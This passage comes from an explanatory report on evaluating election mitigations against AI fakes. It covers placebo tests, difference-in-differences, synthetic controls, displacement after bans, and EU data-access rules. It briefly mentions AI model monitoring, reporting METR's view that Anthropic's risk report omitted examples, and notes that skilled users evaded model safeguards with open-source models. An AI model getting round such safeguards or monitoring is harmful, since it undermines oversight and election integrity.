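| People writing them | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 0 of 19 |
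| Corrections on display | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 13 of 19 |
| Comments on corrections | 124 | 146 | 382 | 3 of 19 |

The payments almost certainly led people to write more corrections. The number of corrections displayed also more than doubled, but it was already rising and ended up slightly below the projection. That gap was no larger than the gaps on most of the placebo dates. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the increase in displayed corrections to the payments.

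The result for comments shows why placebo dates are useful. The model projected that comments would triple without the payments, so the payments appeared to reduce them by 62%, with an interval that excluded zero. But three of the 19 placebo dates produced gaps at least as large in the other direction, so the researchers treat the fall with caution. Extending a straight trend is a risky way to predict three months of growth. This also weakens the result for displayed corrections. If their growth had been about to level off anyway, the payments may have helped after all.

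With 19 placebo dates, the strongest possible result is that the real date ranks first out of 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Because the 90-day periods overlap, the dates are not 19 independent tests, so the evidence is weaker than that. For an election mitigation, a quiet day in another year is also a poor match for the last week of a campaign. The same week before an earlier election would be a better placebo, but a platform may have data on only four earlier elections. The real date could then rank first out of five at best, which would happen by chance one time in five.

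### Difference-in-differences

Platform B offers another way to estimate what would have happened on A. If news and fading interest affected both platforms equally, the fall on B shows how far A would have fallen without the ban:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

effect = (40,000 − 100,000) − (60,000 − 80,000) = −60,000 + 20,000 = −40,000

By this difference-in-differences estimate, the ban prevented 40,000 views a day. The estimate is valid only if views on the two platforms would have changed by the same amount without the ban, even if one platform had more views than the other. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they test it by checking whether views on the two platforms moved together in the weeks before the ban. The estimate is unsafe if they didn't. Moving together makes the assumption more believable, though views could still have diverged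 later for a reason other than the ban.

The estimate also depends on whether the change is measured in views or as a percentage. B lost 20,000 views, or 25% of its total. If A would have lost 25% without the ban, rather than 20,000 views, it would have fallen to 75,000, and the ban's effect would be 35,000. The two assumptions can't both be right when the platforms start at different levels, so evaluators should choose one before they see the results, preferably the one that fits the earlier data better.

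Companies often create a comparison group by accident when they release a feature in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used such a delay on Change.org, where anyone can start a petition. In October 2023 the site gave all users in the US, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with AI, and Australians got it eleven weeks later. Before the release, petitions in the four countries had followed similar trends in style and in the support they attracted, which made Australia a reasonable comparison.

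The median petition became 54 words longer, an increase of about half, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the petitions did no better with the public. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with an interval from −6.4 to +1.3. The researchers could not be sure who had used the tool, so the study measures the effect of offering it. They estimate that AI wrote over half of the petitions in the countries that had the tool.

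A platform could introduce an election label in the same staggered way and measure its effect at almost no cost. Releasing it country by country would make for poor comparisons, because one country might be in the last week of a campaign while another votes eight months later. A state-by-state release in the US would avoid that problem, since states vote for Congress on the same day, but the label could still affect states that don't have it yet because people share posts across state lines.

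### Removing organisations one at a time

Takedowns can also be staggered. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred leading members of a hate organisation at once. It followed a random tenth of each organisation's audience, 26,359 people in all, daily for 44 days. It compared audiences that had lost their leaders with the audiences of organisations that Facebook had not yet removed.

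Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. The removals cut that by nearly half an item, or about a tenth. Views of hateful content from other people also fell, so the drop was not only due to the removed members' own posts disappearing. Those who had seen the most of the removed accounts viewed and posted more hateful content at first, but less than before within two months. An evaluation that ended after two weeks would have recorded the backlash and missed the later improvement.

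The estimate is reliable only if the dates of the removals were unrelated to what the audiences were doing. Thomas and Wahedi say the dates depended on when investigators had collected enough evidence, which is plausible. If Facebook had instead acted whenever an organisation was unusually active, activity would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. Both researchers worked for Meta, and outsiders cannot check the individual data. There were only six removals, so one unusual case could have changed the average a lot.

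### Building a weighted comparison

A mixture of several platforms or countries sometimes makes a good comparison when no single one does. In the invented case, platforms C and D also carried the videos and took no action. Before the ban, C had more views than A and D had fewer, but the average of the two matched A's figures.

| Daily views | A month before the ban | Day of the ban | 30 days after |
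|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 130,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Platform C | 170,000 | 120,000 | 85,000 |
| Platform D | 90,000 | 80,000 | 55,000 |
| Half of C plus half of D | 130,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |

The mixture, known as a synthetic control, gives 70,000 views without the ban, so the ban prevented an estimated 30,000. A computer chooses the weights that best reproduce A's history. The method assumes that a mixture that matched A before the ban would have kept matching it without the ban. Two earlier readings are too few to support that assumption, because some mixture will nearly always fit two numbers. A match over 60 days of ups and downs would be much better evidence. Researchers can also pretend that C had imposed the ban and build a synthetic version of C from the remaining platforms. If a gap of 30,000 appears there too, the result for A may be due to chance.

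*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) applies the method to single posts. Community notes are corrections that users write and that X, formerly Twitter, attaches to misleading posts. The researchers built a synthetic control for each post that received a note, then compared the two after the note appeared. In the example they show, the synthetic control matched the real post on views and every other measure of engagement until the note appeared. They concluded that notes reduce engagement with false posts and slow their spread. The estimate could still be wrong if something else happened at the same time as the note, such as a news report debunking the same claim.

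Corpus and colleagues checked their main result with a synthetic control, adding New Zealand and India to Australia as comparison countries. The findings were the same, so they did not depend on anything specific to Australia.

### When the operators move

In the invented case, difference-in-differences put the ban's effect on A at 40,000 fewer views, but the synthetic control and A's earlier trend both gave 30,000. Displacement would explain the gap. Suppose the operators put more effort into B after losing their accounts on A, and this added 10,000 of B's 60,000 views. Without the ban, B would have fallen by 30,000 to 50,000, instead of by 20,000. A would then have fallen by 30,000 as well, to 70,000, so the ban's effect on A is 30,000 fewer views.

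Those 10,000 views also still reach voters on another platform, so the net reduction is 30,000 − 10,000 = 20,000 views a day, half of the original estimate. Displacement counts twice because it raises B's views above what they would have been and offsets part of the reduction. If 20,000 views had moved, the net reduction would be zero, but the difference-in-differences estimate would still be 40,000.

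Evaluators can look for displacement by counting views on platform B for accounts that opened after the ban and posted the same videos. But operators could move to a platform nobody is monitoring, and their viewers can move too.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities from Reddit to websites of their own. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who say they cannot find a partner, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, from posting. For each community, the study compared posts on Reddit in the 120 days before Reddit acted with posts on the new site in the 120 days after. It fitted a straight line to each period and measured the gap between the lines, leaving out about two weeks on either side of Reddit's action, when people were moving.

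Average daily posts fell by about 14,400 (55%) in the Trump community and by about 2,650 (73%) in the Incels community. Fewer newcomers joined either site. But in the Trump community, a larger share of the posts that mentioned its favourite targets were toxic. Members who used the same name on both sites also became more toxic, so the rise was not simply the result of milder members staying behind. Toxicity did not change significantly in the Incels community.

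The researchers could not see where else members had gone. They also had no comparison group, which made it hard to interpret a climb in posting on the Trump site in the spring of 2020. The climb disappeared when they left out the weeks after the killing of George Floyd, so the protests had probably caused it. Thomas and Wahedi's data included a surge in hateful content at the start of the same protests, but it affected all the audiences, and comparing them removes any change they shared.

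Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, measured displacement across many sites at once. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, on 11 January 2021, and the site stayed offline until 25 February. The researchers used data from Nielsen, a research company that pays people to let it track what they visit on their computers and phones. They compared people who had used Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, but hardly ever Parler.

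On computers, the chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, but the chance of a visit to another fringe site rose by 10.9. On phones, the first fell by 17.6 points and the second rose by 15.9. The shutdown had no significant effect on visits to all the fringe sites taken together. The researchers also ran the comparison on mainstream sites such as YouTube, where they expected no effect, and found none. Fringe sites as a whole became busier while Parler was down, so without the comparison group the shutdown would have seemed to backfire. Much of that growth came from people who had not been using Parler.

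Displacement doesn't always cancel out a ban's effect. In 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, while Switzerland and Britain did not restrict them during the period studied in *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026). The paper uses 677,780 tweets from seven countries to compare users with links to the banned outlets against users without them, inside and outside the EU. Comparing users with and without links adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. If the war in Ukraine changed what everybody in the EU posted, the researchers can estimate that change from the users without links and subtract it.

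Pro-Russian posting fell by 21.7% among EU users linked to RT and Sputnik, and other suppliers of pro-Russian content did not make up for the drop. Parler users could find similar users on a dozen other sites, while RT and Sputnik may have been harder to replace. The two studies also measured different things, since the Parler study counted visits to many sites and the EU study counted posts on one.

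### Why elections are harder

These designs all work best when only one thing changes at a time, which rarely happens during an election campaign. In the three months before the 2026 US midterms, California's law on provenance data for AI images took effect, ChatGPT began responding with cartoons to requests about election fraud, and OpenAI banned the Russian and Iranian operators. If fewer AI fakes circulated that October than in September, a before-and-after comparison could not have shown how much each change contributed.

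People who run influence operations also plan around polling day. Suppose a network's views peak at 100,000 the day before the vote and would drop to 5,000 a week later even without a ban, because nobody needs the content any more. A platform that bans the network at the peak can report a 95% fall. Evaluators can avoid this by using only the days before the vote, but a ban four days before polling leaves only four days of data after the ban. Comparing with a second platform helps only if the operators would have kept to the same timetable on both.

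Companies and officials introduce mitigations where they expect trouble, which can make a useful mitigation look harmful. Suppose a platform adds moderators in the ten elections it considers riskiest, then finds an average of 30 viral fakes per election there and 10 in the others. The moderators seem to have tripled the problem. But if the risky elections would have averaged 50 fakes without them, the moderators prevented 20 per election. Difference-in-differences doesn't necessarily solve this, because the two groups may have passed the parallel trends test before trouble began in one of them, just as the platform added moderators there.

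A written rule for deciding which elections get extra protection would allow a fairer comparison. If the platform scores each election's risk from 0 to 100 and adds moderators at 60 or above, an election that scored 61 should be much like one that scored 59, except for the moderators. Comparing elections just above and just below the line then gives an estimate of the moderators' effect, as long as nobody adjusted a score to get a particular country over the line. Few elections will fall close to the line in any year, so the estimate would be rough.

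There is even less data on votes, because an election produces one result, while views are counted daily on each platform. After the New Hampshire robocall, officials warned the whole state at once, and no neighbouring state could serve as a comparison because no other state held a primary that day. If the warning had reached some towns a day before others, an evaluator could have compared their turnout, which each town reports separately.

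## Getting the data

Nearly every method described so far needs records that a company holds. In late 2026, outsiders could get some of these records, but rarely the most useful ones.

| Measurement | Data needed | Who holds it | Can an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | A random sample of posts, including those later removed | Platforms | In part: many public posts, but not removed posts or private messages |
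| Exposure | Views of each item, and who the viewers were | Platforms; for advertisements, also commercial tracking firms | View totals for many public posts, but almost nothing about the viewers |
| Takedown check | The accounts removed, the date of each removal and what the accounts had done | The platform or AI developer | Seldom, beyond what a company puts in a threat report |
| Effect of a mitigation | Who received it, when, and what they did next | Platforms and AI developers; election officials for turnout | Usually only in partnership with the company |

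### Platform research tools

Journalists and researchers used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that counted each post's likes, comments and shares. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, and offered the Meta Content Library instead.

Meta's Content Library holds public posts from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp Channels, with view counts, which measure exposure better than likes do. But according to The Washington Times (2024), applicants had to belong to a university or a non-profit research organisation, which shut out most newsrooms. At its launch the library covered personal Facebook profiles only if they were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. Approved users can retrieve 500,000 results a week, according to *Meta Content Library*, a guide by the investigative journalism group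 Bellingcat. That is plenty for estimating prevalence, but only among the accounts in the library.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured how much such tools leave out. They set up two accounts and recorded the posts that Instagram and TikTok showed to those accounts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They then looked for the same posts in the Content Library and in TikTok's Research API, which lets approved researchers' software request data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report that the follower threshold alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. These percentages are rough because two accounts can't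 represent all users, but the exclusions apply to every researcher.

New posts can take up to four days to appear in the tools. The fake Slovak recording came out two days before the vote, so a researcher using a tool with that delay might not have found it until the polls had closed. Live streams and Stories, which disappear within a day, never appear.

The tools also leave out much of the information attached to each post. TikTok's tool returned 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sends to a user's browser, and Meta's returned 100 of 236 for an Instagram post. The missing fields include AI labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's visibility. Researchers therefore can't use these tools alone to compare labelled posts with unlabelled ones.

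Takedowns affect prevalence estimates made with these tools, as they did Meta's 1% figure. Suppose 10,000 political posts include 200 deceptive AI fakes (2%), and the platform removes 150 of the fakes along with 1,850 other posts. A researcher who samples the remaining 8,000 posts a month later will estimate a prevalence of about 0.6%, because only 50 fakes are left. The estimate leaves out the 150 fakes that people may have seen before the platform removed them.

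*TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that the API could not retrieve videos from at least 1% of creators, nor almost 10,000 advertisements, and that its error messages did not explain why.

X charges for data that academics could get free until 2023, as Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. X later offered researchers a tier that anybody could buy for $5,000 a month or more. At that price, data for the eight months that Eady and colleagues studied would cost at least $40,000. X's terms also prohibited scraping (using software to copy what a website displays).

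### Political advertising archives

Advertising archives are often easier to use. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to publish a searchable archive of all their advertisements. Each entry must include the sponsor, the dates and the number of people reached, and must stay up for a year after the advertisement last ran. But when a platform removes an advertisement for breaking the law or its own rules, the archive omits the content and the sponsor. An evaluator can therefore count those removals but can't check what the platform removed.

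Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, and both blamed new European rules on labelling and targeting them that were about to take effect. Researchers lost a useful record. Sponsors previously had to declare political advertisements, so a researcher could list a party's advertisements and add up the spending. A sponsor who ignores the ban now has to disguise the advertisement as something else, and a researcher has to find it among all the others.

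Suppose an archive listed 4,000 political advertisements before one election and, after a ban, none before the next. The ban might have stopped them all, or sponsors might have run 1,000 of them under another category. Researchers could estimate how many ran under another category by reading a random sample of the whole archive. But if the archive holds 10 million advertisements, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one of those 1,000. Searching for the names of candidates and parties would find more, but it would miss advertisements that don't name them.

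### The EU's rules on access for researchers

The DSA's strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data for studying those risks.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Internal data: Article 40(4) |
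|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Data that is publicly accessible on the service | Data that the company holds but does not show the public |
| In force since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |

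Internal data could include the dates of takedowns, the number of people who saw a removed post and the results of a company's own experiments. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, who said that researchers had asked for data on the tests that platforms constantly run on their features. If a platform had tested an AI label on a random 1% of users, the records would give evaluators a randomised experiment, which they otherwise lack.

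An application for internal data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher checks whether public data would be enough. If not, they apply through an online portal, either to their own country's regulator or to the one where the company is based. For most large platforms this is Ireland's, Coimisiún na Meán.
2. The regulator checks seven conditions, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, keep the data secure, and ask only for data that the project needs. The project must help people understand systemic risks or assess measures against them, and the results must be free to read.
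3. The regulator where the company is based makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. Another country's regulator can only give an opinion.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, enter mediation or challenge the request in court, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by an Irish law firm.
5. The company provides the data, for example through an API or a secure workspace. The regulator monitors how the researcher uses it and can withdraw access.

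The law therefore explicitly allows access to data for evaluating a mitigation. But the timetable of 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, is harder to fit around an election. The British general election of 2024 came six weeks after the prime minister called it. A researcher who applied on the day an election like that was called would probably get a decision more than two months after the vote. The researcher could still use the data to measure what a takedown had achieved, if the company had kept the data.

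In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe trying to use the new rules to study Romania's annulled 2024 election. Their team wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams had unfairly promoted candidates on TikTok. They asked for user reports, data on sharing outside TikTok, the company's internal enforcement guidelines, and posts that its research tool did not reliably return.

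They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven points. One failure was clerical, because the documents proving their university posts were not in an official language of Ireland. The regulator also found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

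Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, and now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but it favours large universities and makes the route unrealistic for most of the small campaign groups that test AI tools.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access from researchers by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). When Weller spoke in mid-September, they had not approved any. Some applications had been through several rounds of questions and could still succeed. But nearly a year after the rules took effect, nobody had used them to evaluate an election mitigation.

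### Enforcement against X

The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the Act. Of that, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and the rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a defective advertising archive. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that some of the information in the archive was wrong.

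X had no process for assessing applications for data access in the five months after the Article 40 duty took effect, and granted none in that time. It accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, and told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. These details come from a copy of the Commission's decision to fine X, published by Republicans in the US House of Representatives. Marsh and Seiling (2026) analyse the decision in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

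The decision also settled several disputes about public data. Companies can't require researchers to be in the EU, reject them only because they aren't affiliated with an institution, or charge them for the data without offering a free alternative. Eligible researchers can scrape public pages without asking first. X had argued that research must concern EU risks "directly and exclusively", which would have excluded many studies that compare elections in several countries. The Commission accepted such studies as long as they contribute to understanding risks in the EU.

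Researchers have also won access in court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin appeals court ordered X to let Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, collect public data on Hungary's election. The order took effect immediately and, until 30 June, lifted X's usual limits on how much data a researcher can request (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Hungary voted on 12 April, so the researchers had less than eight weeks to collect data before polling day.

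In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its decision. X promised free access, faster decisions, an improved advertising archive and an end to its contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers. It has six months to carry this out, followed by an outside audit (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). A board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, largely because of weaknesses in the audit. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X promised "appropriate volumes" of data without defining them, so researchers could get access and still find half the posts missing.

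X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority over American companies. The Commission has said that it has plenty of evidence and will defend the decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins, other companies will have less reason to follow the Commission's reading of Article 40.

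### What auditors can see

The largest services must also pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors have much better access than researchers. Article 37 entitles them to see all relevant data, enter the company's premises, and get answers to their questions. An auditor could, for example, pick 200 accounts at random from a company's list of takedowns and check the date and grounds of each ban against the company's logs. The company can remove confidential details before publishing the audit report.

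Auditors have mostly checked whether procedures exist, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the year's audits and the companies' own risk assessments do not address whether users are safe. Some auditors do reach unwelcome conclusions. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But companies choose their own auditors, and X switched firms after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits.

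According to TikTok's 2026 assessment, the platform labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-made content on the platform. An auditor could estimate the share that TikTok labels by having people and detectors examine a random sample of videos. If 500 of 10,000 were AI-made and 300 of those had a label, TikTok would be labelling about 60% of AI-made videos. The sample should include removed videos, and the auditor would need to correct for detector errors.

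### Conversations with chatbots

AI developers have no general duty to open their conversation logs to researchers. However, on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). Newly designated services have four months to comply, so OpenAI's duties on audits and data access for ChatGPT begin around the end of the year.

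Nobody has tested what researchers will be able to request. The public-data route is of little use because conversations are private. Researchers might get internal data if they asked for totals, such as how many election requests ChatGPT refused each day, or for the dates when OpenAI banned each account in an influence operation. To get the conversations themselves, they would have to show that this data was not enough. No chatbot other than ChatGPT had its own designation by October 2026, according to the list in Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*.

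Researchers can also study conversations that users have donated or made public. The WildChat project gave people free use of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers record what they typed. Jonathan Nagler, a political scientist at New York University, used WildChat and data from Grok to estimate that between 5% and 18% of queries were political, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Most of the political queries were requests for facts, such as the date of an election.

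Anthropic's estimate that 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting is far lower, but both figures can be right. "Political" is a broader category, and people who use Grok on X are probably more interested in politics than most chatbot users. Neither figure is a share of people. If 100 people ask ten questions each and 18% of the questions are political, 18 people might have asked all the political questions, or all 100 might have asked one or two each. In a Pew survey cited in the same article, 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

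Donated conversations are reasonable evidence about ordinary voters but poor evidence about interference. Someone planning a fake robocall is unlikely to donate the transcript, so a database of donated chats could contain no influence operations even while a developer was banning dozens of them.

Developers can instead publish summaries that protect users' privacy. Anthropic's system, Clio, uses Claude to summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and hides any group with too few users, so staff see topics and totals without reading the chats. But the minimum group size can also hide a campaign run by five people, which may matter more than a popular topic. Outsiders also have to trust that the company grouped the conversations correctly and didn't leave out inconvenient results. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that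 examples missing from Anthropic's public risk report had led it to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

### Objections to opening the data

Platforms have argued that their data is too sensitive to give to researchers. They have reason to worry, since in the Cambridge Analytica affair an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. But the argument is weak for public posts, because companies sell the same data. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could hardly call data too confidential for vetted researchers while offering it to anyone who pays $5,000 a month.

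That reply doesn't work for private messages or chatbot logs, which companies don't sell in this way and which can reveal a person's health, religion or vote. A secure room is a better answer. The researcher sends code to run on the records in a protected computer, and somebody checks the results before they leave. Evaluators often need very little output. The difference-in-differences estimate for two platforms used only four averages, none of which identifies a viewer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the board that brings together Europe's privacy regulators, also favour collecting less personal data.

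Secure rooms make research harder to check because other teams can't download the data and repeat the analysis. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that this conflicts with academic publishing, which depends on reviewers testing results. The company could keep a frozen copy of the data in the room for a second team to use, along with a log of changes to its systems. Such a log would have helped in the dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments.

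A company might also worry about tipping off operators. If it publishes the payment details or writing habits that exposed a network, operators will change them in the next one. This is a good reason to withhold detection methods, but not the date of a ban or the number of accounts, since operators already know they have lost their accounts. The company could release the more sensitive records after six months or a year, when they would be less useful to operators. The election would be over by then, so the records could only help with evaluating the response and preparing for the next election.

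A company that delays sharing its list of accounts has time to edit it. Auditors can detect edits if the company publishes a digital fingerprint of the list on the day of the ban. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. If the company adds some random characters to the file first, outsiders can't work back from the code to the accounts. An auditor who receives the list a year later can recompute the code to check that the list is unchanged, but can't tell from the code whether the original list was complete or accurate.

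Access can also expose researchers to pressure from politicians and platforms. House Republicans obtained the X decision by subpoena, released it, and presented it as proof of European censorship. X has sued researchers over how they collected data, and Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, in 2021. Researchers who study election lies mostly study some politician's supporters, so one party or another will usually have a reason to call the work biased.

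A secure room offers some protection, because researchers who never hold the raw data can't be forced to hand it over. Independent vetting also helps, because it stops companies and politicians from picking the researchers. Meta already sends Content Library applications to CASD, a French secure data centre. Under the DSA, regulators choose who gets internal data, which protects researchers from the companies, but a government that controlled its regulator could approve friendly researchers and reject critics. Publishing every decision with its reasons, including refusals, would make that easier to detect.

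## Estimating harm that did not happen

Even complete access to a company's records would not show evaluators the harm that a mitigation prevented. If a platform closes a network before anyone sees its posts, the records show some closed accounts and an ordinary election. They would show the same if the network would have failed anyway. To estimate what would have happened without the mitigation, evaluators need other sources of evidence, such as similar operations that nobody stopped, people who considered making a fake but decided against it, or simulations.

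The elections of 2024 raise this problem on a large scale. AI did little visible damage to them, and there are three main explanations.

### Three explanations for a quiet year

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Mitigations worked | Serious attempts appear in company logs, and there is more harm where safeguards are weak |
| The threat was weak | There is little harm even where safeguards are weak |
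| The harm went unseen | Researchers who search private messages, ordinary text and local races find more of it |

Meta's review of the year relied on the first two at once. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that the risks from generative AI had not materialised in a significant way and that Meta's existing policies had "proved sufficient". He also reported that covert networks had gained only small improvements in productivity from AI, which, if true, would mean that rules aimed at AI had little to prevent.

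All three explanations predict a quiet election, so observing one can't show which is right. Suppose an evaluator initially considers them equally likely, then learns that a platform with almost no safeguards also had a quiet election. The evaluator judges that this would happen 30% of the time if mitigations were what kept other platforms quiet, 90% of the time if the threat was weak, and 80% of the time if harm was going unseen. The probabilities of the three explanations then become 15%, 45% and 40%. The finding makes the first explanation much less likely but barely changes the relative likelihood of the other two.

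A rough version of this comparison is possible for 2024. According to Clegg, several influence operations moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards than Meta's, and fake videos about the US election that American intelligence agencies linked to Russia appeared on X and Telegram instead of Facebook. So the platforms with weaker safeguards did get more fakes. Nobody has shown that voters who used those platforms were more affected. That fits a weak threat better than effective mitigations, but hardly anyone has measured the effect on voters.

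*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) also found that most of the deepfakes it examined came from low-visibility accounts and drew small audiences. X accounts with large followings shared few of them. The study concluded that the danger came from a few targeted fabrications credible enough to pass as evidence, not from the number of deepfakes. But platforms ranked and moderated posts throughout the campaign, which may partly explain the small audiences.

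Demand for AI fakes may have been low because people with large followings didn't need them. Tuquero gives the example of Trump's false claim, repeated in speeches and interviews without AI, that illegal immigrants were being brought into the US to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

### Why some people held back

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including people who make political content and people who try to stop it. Both places held national elections in 2024. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials interviewed had mostly expected deceptive deepfakes but had seen few.

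The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal was flattering or hostile. They reserved "deepfake" for hostile portrayals that hid the use of AI. Much of what they saw was openly artificial, such as cartoonish tributes to India's prime minister, or opposition leaders' faces swapped into a Bollywood scene. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said he made one image more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was not real, and he thought the message got through anyway.

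Fear of the law was one reason for this openness. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an Indian AI start-up, stopped making such content for a time after a deepfake of an actress caused a national scandal, and later put a visible watermark on his work. Taiwan had made distributing deepfakes of candidates a crime punishable by prison. Reputation mattered too. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a popular Instagram page and a marketing firm, said the industry was small and he would lose work if people caught him doing something shady.

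A fake also has to fit what people already find plausible. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew that a video of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was false because a real statement would have caused an international outcry. Daepp and her colleagues found that people mostly used deceptive deepfakes in short periods when the facts were unclear, such as during border clashes and the media blackouts before elections. The Slovak recording of 2023 came out during one of these blackouts.

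These restraints work on people whom others can identify. They do little to stop a foreign government, or an anonymous group that can delete its accounts and open new ones. Safeguards in AI models were weaker still against skilled users, who told the researchers they ran open-source models on their own computers. The safeguards did seem to restrict ordinary users. The AI images that circulated during a later border conflict in India showed cartoon blood at most, as one would expect from image generators that refuse gore.

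The interviews have a weakness as evidence about restraint. People who agree to talk to researchers, often under their own names, have reputations to protect and reason to describe themselves as careful. The researchers also interviewed no content creators in Taiwan, so their account of what motivates creators comes from India.

Their findings make the first two explanations hard to separate. If a law makes influencers afraid to post fakes, the threat is weak because a mitigation worked, but company logs won't record that. The findings also support the third explanation. An Indian influencer told them that ChatGPT could write many versions of one message, which stopped fact-checkers from noticing that the posts were part of a paid campaign. A count of deepfakes would not include this use of AI.

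### What the advertisements of 2026 change

According to Deck, American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made ads in 2024 and $187 million in the 2026 midterms. This growth affects each explanation differently.

The growth in AI-generated campaign advertisements by 2026 weakens the idea that AI companies' safeguards were the reason campaigns made limited use of AI in 2024. Safeguards still existed in 2026, and sponsors made the advertisements despite them. OpenAI (2024) announced that January, in *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*, that it would not let people build applications for political campaigning, but campaigns did not have to use OpenAI's tools. The growth is much weaker evidence about safeguards against covert deception, since these were paid advertisements, most of them legal.

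Whether the weak-threat explanation still holds depends on why the threat was weak. If AI content did little in 2024 because political content in general moves few votes, then $187 million of it could also have moved few. If the threat was weak because campaigns were nervous about using AI, the explanation no longer holds, because that nervousness lasted less than two years and the calm of 2024 was a poor guide to what followed.

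Legal and reputational risks also seem to be a weaker restraint than they were in Taiwan and India. PolitiFact examined a series of hostile advertisements in which a group called Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike James Talarico at events that never took place. In one, he appeared to proclaim that somebody had helped him reckon with his whiteness and masculinity, while a woman hurried her children past. The group put its name to the advertisements. An outside group has less to lose than a candidate who is on the ballot.

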